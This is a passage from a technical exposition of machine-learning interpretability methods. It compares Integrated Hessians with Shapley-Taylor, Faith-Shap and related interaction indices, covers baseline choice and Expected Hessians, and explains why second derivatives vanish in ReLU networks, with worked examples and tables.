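The main alternative to IH comes from cooperative game theory, where players share the payoff of a game. Here the players are the features, which start at their baseline values and switch to their input values one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it switches, and its **Shapley value** is the average of this credit over all orders. In a pure interaction of s features, the output changes only when the last of them switches. Each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/s of that change.

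Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend this procedure to groups. The user chooses an order k, the size of the largest groups that receive a score. For k = 2, a single feature gets the effect of switching it first:

STᵢ = f(x_{i}) − f(x')

To score a pair, take a random order, switch on only the features that come before both i and j, and compute the second difference for i and j. The **Shapley-Taylor index** is the average over all orders:

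STᵢⱼ = (2/d) · Σ δᵢⱼ(T) / C(d−1, |T|)

The sum runs over all groups T that contain neither i nor j. δᵢⱼ(T) is the second difference when the features in T have their input values and all others except i and j have their baseline values, and C(d−1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items out of d − 1. With two features, the index equals the second difference. With three, it is 2/3 of the second difference with the third feature at its baseline value plus 1/3 of the second difference with that feature at its input value.

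Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the index alone satisfies five axioms. Four extend the axioms of the Shapley value: linearity, symmetry, completeness and a rule for features whose contribution never depends on the others. The fifth, the **interaction-distribution axiom**, gives groups smaller than k no credit from a larger pure interaction that contains them. For k = 2, single features therefore get no credit from any interaction, and the credit for an interaction of three or more features is split equally among the pairs within it.

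Applied to the same functions, with every input value equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the two methods give:

| Function | Output change | IH pair total | IH self terms | Shapley-Taylor pair | Shapley-Taylor single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| x₁²x₂ | 1 | 4/9 | 4/9, 1/9 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂ | −1/8 | 0 | −1/4, 1/8 | −1/8 | 0, 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 2/9 each | 1/9 each | 1/3 each | 0 each |
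| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −2 | 1, 1 |

The last row is the exclusive-or polynomial. Shapley-Taylor assigns 1 to each feature alone and −2 to their combination. The IH matrix includes half of the negative interaction in the self terms, which lowers each from 1 to 1/2.

The Shapley-Taylor index gives features 1 and 2 the same pair score, 1/3, in both x₁x₂x₃ and (1/3)x₁x₂, although in x₁x₂x₃ they have no effect without feature 3. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the largest groups it scores also receive credit for the interactions of still larger ones. They note that a higher k reduces this effect but makes the explanation longer. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object more strongly that the index favours the largest groups too much, which makes the scores at every level less useful.

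Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index as an approximation of IH that samples coalitions (groups of switched-on features). For the function x₁x₂, there are only four coalitions and the index uses all of them, so its value of 1 is exact, whereas IH gives 1/2. The index also satisfies the axioms of IH, so those axioms do not determine a unique method.

### Three weightings of the same mixed derivative

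The exact relation between the methods appears when all of them integrate the same quantity. Switching features on and off yields outputs only at the corners of a box. The **multilinear extension** fills in the interior:

F(z) = Σ f(x_S) · Π zᵢ (for i in S) · Π (1 − zᵢ) (for i not in S), summed over all groups S

For zᵢ between 0 and 1, F(z) is the expected output if each feature i independently takes its input value with probability zᵢ and its baseline value otherwise. Let Mᵢⱼ(u) be the mixed derivative of F with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ at the point on the diagonal of the box where every coordinate of z equals u. Since F is linear in each coordinate separately, Mᵢⱼ(u) is the expected second difference for i and j when each other feature independently takes its input value with probability u.

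To derive the weights, let each feature switch on at a random time, uniform between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and at time u each feature is on with probability u.

The **Shapley interaction index**, an older score from game theory, treats i and j as a single player that switches on at a time drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. It takes the second difference given the features that are already on. The index is therefore ∫₀¹ Mᵢⱼ(u) du, with a weight of 1 at every u.

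The Shapley-Taylor index uses the features that switched on before both i and j, that is, before the earlier of their two times. Both times are later than u with probability (1 − u)², so the earlier time has density 2(1 − u), and the index is ∫₀¹ 2(1 − u) · Mᵢⱼ(u) du.

For IH, the function to explain is F, the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, so every Δᵢ is 1. The single-integral formula for IH then gives a pair total of ∫₀¹ (−2u ln u) · Mᵢⱼ(u) du.

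| Position u | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | IH pair total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Whole diagonal | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The IH weight never exceeds the Shapley-Taylor weight. The two weights differ most near the baseline, where few other features are on and the second difference mostly reflects the pair itself.

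For a pure interaction of s features worth 1, the extension is the product of their zᵢ, and Mᵢⱼ(u) = u^(s−2) for any pair in the group. The three integrals are then 1/(s − 1), 2/(s(s − 1)) and 2/s²:

| Size of the interaction | Shapley interaction index, each pair (all pairs) | Shapley-Taylor, each pair (all pairs) | IH, each pair total (all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1/2 (1/2) |
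| 3 | 1/2 (3/2) | 1/3 (1) | 2/9 (2/3) |
| 4 | 1/3 (2) | 1/6 (1) | 1/8 (3/4) |
| 10 | 1/9 (5) | 1/45 (1) | 1/50 (9/10) |

For an interaction among s features, the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index add up to s/2 times the size of the interaction, so they exceed it when s is three or more. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to the recursive axiom, which the index satisfies instead of completeness. Under this axiom, the score for a pair of features i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent.

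Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the excess with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where the three pair scores sum to 3c/2. Subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two features restores the correct total. Each feature is then left with 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6 even though each feature alone adds 1. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores would not add up.)

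Another of their examples is a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are on. The extension is z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − 2z₁z₂z₃. The mixed derivative for any pair is 1 − 2u on the diagonal, which integrates to zero from u = 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction index is therefore zero for every pair, although no feature can make the output 1 by itself. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and the single features nothing. IH gives each pair 1/18 and each single feature 5/18.

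The weights of IH come from applying the Shapley value twice. When feature i switches on at time u, the expected change in output is the slope of F in zᵢ at the diagonal point u. Averaging this slope over u gives both the Shapley value of i and its IG score for F, so applying IG twice to F is the same as applying the Shapley value twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the result **Recursive Shapley**. In a pure interaction of s features, it gives each pair 2/s² of the value and each single feature 1/s², and they prove that it is the only linear method with this rule.

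IH on the model itself gives the same scores as Recursive Shapley if no exponent in the model exceeds 1, as in x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃. Otherwise the scores can differ, because game-theoretic methods use only the model's values at the corners, where each feature is set to either its baseline or its input value. At (1,1), x₁²x₂ has the same corner values as x₁x₂, so Recursive Shapley gives both functions a pair total of 1/2 and self terms of 1/4 each. IH accounts for the square in x₁²x₂ and gives a pair total of 4/9, with self terms of 4/9 for x₁ and 1/9 for x₂.

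### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two gradient-based methods that pass the baseline test. **Augmented IH** gives single features and pairs their own pure parts directly, and uses IH only for what remains. For a group T of one or two features, the score is

IH*_T(f) = P_T(x) + IH_T(f − Σ P_S), with the sum over all groups S of at most two features

Here IH_T is the self term of a single feature or the pair total of a pair. By linearity, the formula for a pair reduces to three terms:

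IH*ᵢⱼ = (second difference with all other features at baseline) + 2Γᵢⱼ(f) − 2Γᵢⱼ(f with all other features held at baseline)

The last term requires a separate path for each pair, along which only those two features change. The correction gives x₁x₂ a pair score of 1 and x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂ a pair score of −1/8, and the single features get a score of 0 in both cases. The scores for x₁x₂x₃ don't change, so single features still get some of the credit for interactions among three or more features.

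**Sum of Powers** removes that share as well. Like Shapley-Taylor, it gives single features only the effect they have alone. For a monomial that contains s features, where s is at least 3, the score of a pair is

SPᵢⱼ = (mᵢ + mⱼ) / ((s − 1)·|m|) · x^m

The rule has a simple interpretation. IG first gives feature i its share mᵢ/|m|. The Shapley value then divides that share equally among the s − 1 partners of i. The pair's score is the part of i's share assigned to j plus the part of j's share assigned to i. For a general function, the same two steps give

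SPᵢⱼ = Shapⱼ(φᵢ, with xᵢ held at its input value) + Shapᵢ(φⱼ, with xⱼ held at its input value)

where Shapⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j. The function x₁²x₂x₃ at (1,1,1) separates the methods:

| Method | Pair 1,2 | Pair 1,3 | Pair 2,3 | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH and augmented IH | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 each |
| Sum of Powers | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
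| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Sum of Powers gives more credit to the pairs that contain the squared feature, which Shapley-Taylor does not separate from the other pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that augmented IH and Sum of Powers, like IH, are each the only method for analytic functions that is linear, satisfies the continuity condition and follows its own rule for monomials. They doubt that a single best method exists. In their view, a method that gives larger interactions only to the largest available groups suits users looking for strong interactions of a given size, and a recursive method suits users who want to see interactions of every size up to that limit.

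### The case for the original split

The repairs break the link between the matrix and the IG scores. For x₁²x₂ at (1,1), IG gives 2/3 to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2. The rows of the IH matrix reproduce these scores:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Feature 2 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Augmented IH gives the pair the whole value of 1. Dividing it equally between the two pair entries produces row sums of 1/2 each. Whenever both self terms are zero and the two pair entries are equal, the row sums are equal, so they cannot match unequal IG scores. No method can therefore always pass the baseline test, keep the two pair entries equal, and have row sums that match IG.

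The two entries for a pair can be unequal. For x₁²x₂, the two terms of Sum of Powers are 2/3 and 1/3. Placing one in each row, with zeros on the diagonal, reproduces the IG scores. This works for any number of features, because the Shapley values of i's partners add up to φᵢ minus the single-feature score of i, which is what φᵢ would be if only feature i had moved. The drawback is that the cell for "j's part in the score of i" differs from the cell for "i's part in the score of j".

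Janizek and colleagues defend IH by linking its rows to the IG scores, with each cell giving one feature's contribution to its own score or another feature's. Under this interpretation, the self terms of x₁x₂ are justified. The IG score of feature 1 is x₁x₂/2, which depends equally on x₁ and x₂, so applying IG to that score divides it equally between the two features.

They also write that the Shapley-Taylor index lacks any such relationship between interactions and single-feature attributions, and call the choice between the two properties subjective. For order 2, however, the index does have one. In a pure interaction of s features, with s at least 2, feature i belongs to s − 1 pairs, each with a score of 2/(s(s − 1)). Half of their sum is 1/s, the Shapley value of i. By linearity, for every model,

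Shapley value of i = STᵢ + ½ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ STᵢⱼ

Shapley-Taylor can explain Shapley values row by row and still pass the baseline test, because the Shapley value divides a pure pair interaction equally. IH is the natural choice for explaining IG scores, which don't divide such an interaction equally.

Two examples from Janizek and colleagues show how such an explanation works. One is a film review that praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast". In DistilBERT, the word "nonprofessional" has a negative self term, but its IG score is positive because its interactions with the surrounding words outweigh that term. The other is a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The presence of venetoclax is the most important feature, but its IG score varies between samples. A strong negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin,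 explains some of that variation.

In both cases, the row breaks down an attribution that would otherwise be hard to understand. But the negative self term of "nonprofessional" does not prove that the word alone would lower the output. In x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂, for example, feature 1 has a self term of −1/4 but no effect alone. The user can find the effect of a feature alone by calculating f(x_{i}) − f(x'), which takes only one more evaluation of the model.

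### Interactions among three or more features

Applying IG k times gives scores for groups of up to k features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the rule for monomials by extending the random draw described above. A group's share is the probability that k draws with replacement, each picking feature i with probability mᵢ/|m|, include every member of the group and no other feature. For x₁x₂x₃ and k = 3, there are 27 equally likely sequences. All three features appear in 6 of them, only the two features of a given pair in 6, and only a given single feature in 1. The triple therefore gets only 2/9 of the credit for a purely three-way interaction, while each pair also gets 2/9 and each single feature gets 1/27.

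More rounds reduce the misplaced credit, because a longer sequence of draws is more likely to include every feature:

| Rounds of IG | Share of x₁x₂ that goes to the pair | Share of x₁x₂x₃ that goes to the triple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 7/8 | 4/9 |

Augmented IH, Sum of Powers and Shapley-Taylor can also be extended to groups of up to k features, for any k. All three give the credit for a pure interaction of up to k features entirely to the group of those features, so at k = 3 the triple gets all the credit for x₁x₂x₃. They differ only in how they divide the credit for larger interactions. Shapley-Taylor divides it equally among the groups of size k, Sum of Powers gives more to groups whose features have larger exponents, and augmented IH spreads it over groups of every size up to k.

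Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, takes a different approach to interactions that are too large. Shapley values are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits the outputs at the corners, under a particular weighting of the corners. Faith-Shap replaces the linear function with a polynomial of order k. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index defined by such a fit that satisfies the extended versions of the four Shapley axioms.

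For x₁x₂x₃ and k = 2, the Faith-Shap polynomial must be exact when all features are off and when all are on, and the other six corners have equal weight. The best fit gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. The scores sum to 1, but the single features get negative credit even though none has a negative effect on the function, because Faith-Shap scores are chosen to approximate the function well at all corners at once.

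Butler and colleagues describe higher-order IG in terms of operators. An operator Aᵢ turns a model f into a new function, the IG score of feature i. These operators are linear and can be applied in any order with the same result. Two of them give the cells of IH, and three give third-order scores aᵢⱼₖ = AᵢAⱼAₖf. Summing a third-order score over one of its indices gives the second-order score:

Σₖ aᵢⱼₖ = Γᵢⱼ

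The scores of each order therefore break down the scores one order below. Butler and colleagues represent the second-order scores as a graph, with features as nodes, pair entries as edges and self terms as loops. A feature's IG score is the sum over the edges at its node, including its loop. Third-order scores also need triangles in the structure. They include entries such as a₁₁₂ and a₁₂₂, which belong to the same pair but can have different values. Butler and colleagues find this difference hard to interpret and suggest adding these entries together for display.

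The true function in their synthetic test was

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

The third-order scores from the fitted model recovered its two triples.

The second-order scores could not have identified the triples. At (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, 3x₁x₂x₃ has pair totals of 2/3 and self terms of 1/3. The function

(4/3)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

has exactly the same IH matrix, yet it contains no three-way interaction. A third round of IG separates the two functions, because it gives the triple 2/3 in the first and zero in the second.

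Butler and colleagues also explained three valuations from a six-feature model of house prices in Taipei. The IG scores differed between the houses, but the second-order graphs were similar. Distance to the nearest metro station, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly, while other features contributed in isolation. Unlike in the synthetic test, these graphs could not be compared with a known set of interactions.

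## Choosing a baseline or averaging over many

The choice of baseline affects pairs even more than single features, because a pair entry contains two differences from the baseline, ΔᵢΔⱼ. For f = x₁x₂ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the pair total is always Δ₁Δ₂/2. At the input (1,1), four baselines give very different matrices for this one function:

| Baseline | Output change | Self term of feature 1 | Self term of feature 2 | Pair total |
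|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 7/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (0.5,0.5) reduces the pair's share of the output change from a half to a sixth. Writing the function in terms of the differences shows where the rest goes:

x₁x₂ = x₁'x₂' + x₂'Δ₁ + x₁'Δ₂ + Δ₁Δ₂

With a zero baseline, only the last term remains. With the baseline (0.5,0.5), the two middle terms, which are single-feature effects, contribute 1/4 each. Other methods that use a baseline have the same problem. For example, the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair, Δ₁Δ₂, falls from 1 to 1/4.

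*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) warns that wrong baseline values can make one interaction among many features look like a large number of simpler ones. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is a single three-way interaction when the baseline is zero, but a baseline with no zero values adds three pair effects and three single-feature effects. The paper proposes learning the baseline values with a penalty on these simpler effects. For x₁x₂, the baseline (0,0) leaves no simpler effects.

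IH assigns no interactions to a feature that equals its baseline value, as the baseline (1,0) shows. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar of 0. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives blood sugar no credit for the high predicted risk, and IH would give it no interaction with any other feature. In images, a black baseline has the same effect on black pixels.

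### Expected Hessians

If no single input represents absence, a set of inputs can serve as the baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which averages IG scores over baselines drawn from the training data. Expected Gradients beat IG with a single baseline on 17 of 18 benchmark measures for single-feature scores, mostly by small margins.

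**Expected Hessians**, which Janizek and colleagues propose, does the same for IH. With x' drawn from the baseline data and s and t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the scores are

E[Γᵢⱼ] = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ')(xⱼ − xⱼ') · st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + st(x − x'))]  for i ≠ j

E[Γᵢᵢ] = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ') · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + st(x − x')) + (xᵢ − xᵢ')² · st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x' + st(x − x'))]

If the baseline data contain only one point, this is ordinary IH. The method does not need a full path for every baseline, because one random position per baseline is enough:

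1. Draw a baseline x' from the data.
2. Draw s and t, and set u = st.
3. Compute the gradient and the Hessian at x' + u(x − x').
4. For each pair, multiply the second derivative by u and by both differences from this baseline. On the diagonal, also add the slope times the difference.
5. Repeat, and average the results.

The factor in step 4 is u rather than −u ln u, because multiplying two uniform numbers already produces small values of u more often. The differences between the input and the baseline must stay inside the average, since they change with each baseline drawn. Janizek and colleagues' printed sampling formula puts them outside the sum, which is correct only for a single baseline.

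For each baseline, the cells sum to f(x) − f(x'). Averaging over the baselines gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ E[Γᵢⱼ] = f(x) − E[f(x')]

When the matrix is averaged over many baselines, its cells sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over those baselines. If a patient's predicted risk equals that average, the cells sum to zero, even if that risk is high.

Averaging over baselines also adds noise. For x₁x₂ at (1,1) with a zero baseline, estimating the pair entry of 0.25 from 200 random path positions gives a standard error of 0.016. If the baselines are also random, with each feature drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the standard error rises to 0.044. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than IG before its scores add up correctly.

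### How correlation enters the scores

For f = x₁x₂, the expected pair entry has a simple form. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the feature means in the baseline data. Each difference xᵢ − xᵢ' equals (xᵢ − μᵢ) − (xᵢ' − μᵢ). When the two differences are multiplied out, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

E[Γ₁₂] = ¼ · [(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) + Cov(x₁', x₂')]

The covariance, which measures how the two features vary together in the baseline data, is therefore part of the score for every input. Suppose that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8:

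| Input | Pair total with the mean as the only baseline | Pair total averaged over the data |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| (1, −0.5) | −0.25 | 0.15 |

Even the mean input gets a positive interaction. Most baselines lie above the mean in both features or below it in both, so the input's differences from the baseline usually have the same sign and their product is positive. At (1, −0.5), the covariance reverses the sign of the score. The self terms compensate: at the mean input they are −0.6 each, which brings the sum of all the cells to −0.8, the output (0) minus the average output (0.8).

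Correlation in the baselines cannot create an interaction in an additive model, because every pair entry is zero for every baseline. But it can change the size and sign of an interaction in a non-additive model.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) shows the same effect in SHAP values, which are Shapley values with the absent features averaged over the data. Its example is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with standardised features. The interaction part is 2x₁x₂ plus twice the correlation, and the main effects are x₁ and x₂, each minus twice the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the SHAP value of feature 1 at (1, −0.7) is zero, because its main effect of 0.4 cancels its half of the interaction, −0.4. Expected Hessians also gives feature 1 a row sum of zero, from a self term of 0.2 and a pair entry of −0.2.

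The sign of the covariance term depends on a detail of the method. Janizek and colleagues describe Expected Hessians as Expected Gradients applied to itself, but their formula uses the same baseline in both rounds. Drawing a new, independent baseline for the second round changes the result to

¼ · [(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) − Cov(x₁', x₂')]

Both versions have the same row sums, so a completeness check cannot distinguish them. A positive pair entry at a typical input is therefore weak evidence that the two features interact to raise the model's output.

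Shuffling each feature separately across the baselines removes the covariance but creates unrealistic combinations of values. Comparing entries between inputs can also remove it. For x₁x₂, the covariance adds the same amount to every entry, so it shifts a plot of the entries without changing its shape. Averaging the entries over the whole data set, however, removes the interaction at individual inputs, and the average pair total for x₁x₂ is exactly the covariance.

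Averaging over baselines doesn't entirely solve the problem of features that equal their baseline value. If the baseline features are uncorrelated, the expected pair entry for the function x₁x₂ is still zero whenever either feature equals its baseline mean.

### Comparing four baselines

Janizek and colleagues tested four choices of baseline on simulated data, where the label was a weighted sum of products of feature pairs. They scored each choice by how quickly a network's error rose when they removed the interactions that IH ranked highest. The four choices were:

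- the minimum of each feature in the training data, similar to a black image
- one random point, drawn uniformly from the range of each feature
- many random points drawn in the same way
- many samples from the training data

Both averages did better than both single baselines, and the training data did best.

The formula for x₁x₂ suggests why. The features were independent with mean 0, so averaging over the training data gives each pair a score proportional to its true term in the label, while using the minimum as the baseline does not. Suppose the minimum is −3 for every feature and two pairs have equal weights. A pair with values 2 and −2 contributes −4 to the label, and a pair with values 0.1 and 0.1 contributes only 0.01. The products of their differences from the baseline are 5 and 9.61, so IH would rank the negligible pair first.

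The experiment did not include a single baseline at the mean, which would give the same scores as averaging over the training data if the network had learned the products exactly. The result shows that the minimum and a random point are poor baselines for this task, but it does not show that averaging is better than a well-chosen single baseline. The features were also independent, so the covariance term had no effect.

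### Heart disease

Clinical data often have no natural baseline, since nobody has a blood pressure or cholesterol level of zero. Janizek and colleagues used Expected Hessians on a heart disease data set with 298 patients and 13 features, including age, sex, blood pressure and the results of heart tests. They trained a small network on 238 patients, and it classified 87% of the other 60 correctly. They drew the baselines from the training set and took 200 samples for each explanation, which they thought was probably more than necessary. To do this with the path explain package on PyPI, a user only has to pass the training data as the baseline and turn on averaging.

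They plotted the interactions of all patients against the feature values and found several patterns:

- A higher maximum heart rate during exercise lowered the predicted risk, and more so for men than for women.
- More major vessels with calcium deposits raised the predicted risk, but this feature interacted negatively with being female. Janizek and colleagues connect this with the under-recognition of heart disease in women.
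- An abnormal change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise (ST depression) mattered less when many vessels contained calcium.

The make-up of the baseline data affects how to read such plots. About two thirds of the patients were men. A baseline of the same sex as the patient contributes nothing to interactions with sex, so only about a third of the sampled baselines contribute for a man, compared with two thirds for a woman. The same learned interaction can therefore produce scores about twice as large for women.

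*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises Expected Gradients for giving all baselines equal weight, however relevant they are to the input. In the clinical example, a doctor might prefer to compare a patient only with healthy people of the same age. The doctor would then be asking a different question and would get a different matrix.

### Baselines for text

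For DistilBERT, Janizek and colleagues used what they call the zero embedding as the baseline. It is the embedding of token 0, not a vector of zeros. Token 0 normally fills the unused positions after a short text. Those positions have the same embedding in the input and the baseline, so their rows and columns in the interaction matrix contain only zeros.

Each explanation used 256 samples. A DistilBERT embedding has 768 components, so the entry for two words is the sum of 768², or 589,824, cells. A word's self term is a sum of the same number of cells, including the interactions among the word's own components.

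It is doubtful that padding represents a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which generate text one token at a time never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as an absence of information. The model in that paper learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token's embedding is a more natural baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models and works well only when the path stays close to inputs like those the model was trained on.

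These two papers discuss IG, but IH is even more sensitive to the model's behaviour near the baseline, because it puts more weight on the first half of the path. For slopes, that half receives 85% of the weight, compared with 50% in IG.

Choosing a baseline also means choosing which tokens to replace. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which applies IG to models that process both text and images, replaces the user's text with padding but leaves the template and special tokens unchanged. The unchanged tokens would have no interactions in an IH matrix because they would be part of the fixed context.

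### When a single baseline is better

Janizek and colleagues do not expect averaging to help when there is an obvious natural baseline. Their leukaemia model has an input for each of 46 drugs, which is 1 if the sample received the drug and 0 if not, so they used a baseline of zeros. Because each sample received two drugs, the rows for the other 44 in the interaction matrix are zero. Averaging over the training data would include baselines with some of those 44 drugs, and the matrix could then show interactions for drugs the sample never received.

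A natural baseline may change only part of an input. *Beyond Attention* (2026) explains a model of gut bacteria in which each token combines a species with its abundance. The baseline keeps the species and sets the abundance to zero. The aim is to measure how much the abundance matters, and an all-zero token would remove the species as well.

A single baseline is also the right choice for explaining the difference between two particular cases. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider a bank that wants to know why its forecast of credit losses changed from one year to the next, with the earlier year's inputs as the baseline. Averaging over several earlier runs would explain the difference from an average forecast instead of the change the bank asked about.

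If several baselines make sense, it is safer to calculate an interaction matrix for each before averaging them, because opposite signs can cancel. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), the baselines (0,0) and (0,2) give pair totals of 1/2 and −1/2, which average to zero.

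## ReLU networks and the SoftPlus replacement

Integrated Hessians (IH) uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Applying the IH formulas directly to such a network therefore reveals no interactions, however strongly the features interact. Torop and colleagues point out that ReLU is the only activation function in ResNet and VGG, two popular families of image classifiers.

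### Why the second derivatives are zero

ReLU(z) has slope 0 for negative z and slope 1 for positive z, with a kink at z = 0. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU to the sum, so it is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to the sum. The kinks divide the input space into regions with flat boundaries. No unit switches on or off inside a region, so the network there is a chain of linear functions, which is itself linear.

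Within a region, the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero. The gradient jumps at a boundary, so the second derivatives don't exist there, but a path point almost never lands exactly on one. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zeros for the pair entries, normally without an error message.

The features can still interact. They act additively within a region, so all interactions in a ReLU network come from the kinks.

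### One ReLU unit by hand

For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1,1) with the baseline (0,0), either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and the two together raise it to 1. The path crosses the kink at u = 1/2. The slope in each feature is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so IG gives each feature 1/2.

With all second derivatives equal to zero, the IH formulas leave only the slope term of each self term:

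Γ₁₁ = ∫ (−ln u) du from 1/2 to 1 = (1 − ln 2)/2 = 0.153

Applying IG twice gives a different answer. For an input beyond the kink, the path from the baseline reaches the kink at s = 1/(x₁ + x₂), and the slope is 1 on the rest of the path. The IG score of feature 1 is therefore

φ₁(x) = x₁ · (1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂))

This function is differentiable beyond the kink, so a second round of IG is possible. Its slope in x₂ is x₁/(x₁ + x₂)², which equals 1/(4t) at the point (t, t). The pair entry is

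Γ₁₂ = ∫ 1/(4t) dt from 1/2 to 1 = (ln 2)/4 = 0.173

The row has to sum to 1/2, which leaves 0.327 for the self term.

| | Each self term | Each pair entry | Sum of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with zero second derivatives | 0.153 | 0 | 0.307 |
| IG applied twice | 0.327 | 0.173 | 1 |

The two results differ because the derivation of the formulas moves a derivative inside an integral, which isn't valid here. At almost every path position s, a small increase in x₂ leaves the slope unchanged at 0 or 1, so the derivative inside the integral is zero. But the increase also moves the kink closer to the baseline, so more of the path lies beyond the kink and φ₁ rises.

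The formulas work if the second derivative includes the kink. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) represent the second derivative at the kink with a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. In the example, the weight −u ln u at the kink is (ln 2)/2. Because x₁ + x₂ rises by 2 along the path, the spike's area is 1/2 when measured in u. Multiplying the weight by this area gives (ln 2)/4, the correct pair entry.

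The same reasoning applies to a whole ReLU network. Suppose that the path crosses a boundary at position u and the gradient jumps there by a vector J. This crossing adds

ΔᵢΔⱼ · (−u ln u) · JᵢJⱼ / (J₁Δ₁ + … + J_dΔ_d)

to the cell for i and j. Adding up all the crossings gives the exact pair entries, but in a large network the path may cross a great many boundaries, and the program would have to find every one.

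Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce exclusive-or on inputs of 0 and 1:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

By linearity, the pair entry at (1,1) is −2 · 0.173 = −0.347, and each self term is 1 − 2 · 0.327 = 0.347. These have the same signs as the values for the exclusive-or polynomial, −0.5 and 0.5. If the second derivatives are zero, the pair entries are also zero and each self term becomes 0.693.

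### Detecting the failure

Both examples fail a completeness check. The cells sum to 0.307 instead of 1 for the single unit, and to 1.386 instead of 0 for exclusive-or. But if the program computes the self terms by subtraction, the check cannot detect the problem. The single unit then gets self terms of 1/2 and pair entries of 0, as if the features did not interact.

Taking differences between IG scores at neighbouring points avoids second derivatives. At (0.75, 0.75), for example, the slope of φ₁ in x₂ is exactly 1/3. Moving x₂ to 0.85 gives φ₁ = 0.281, and moving it to 0.65 gives 0.214, so the estimated slope is (0.281 − 0.214)/0.2 = 0.335. Averaging such slopes over the path and multiplying by Δ₂ gives the pair entry.

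The steps must not be too small, because a program approximates IG by a sum over a finite number of path points, and its φ₁ changes only when the kink passes one of them. With 100 points and a step of 0.001 in either direction, the kink usually passes none, and the difference is zero. For the same reason, applying automatic differentiation to such a program reproduces the incorrect formulas.

### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

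Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth function that closely resembles it:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

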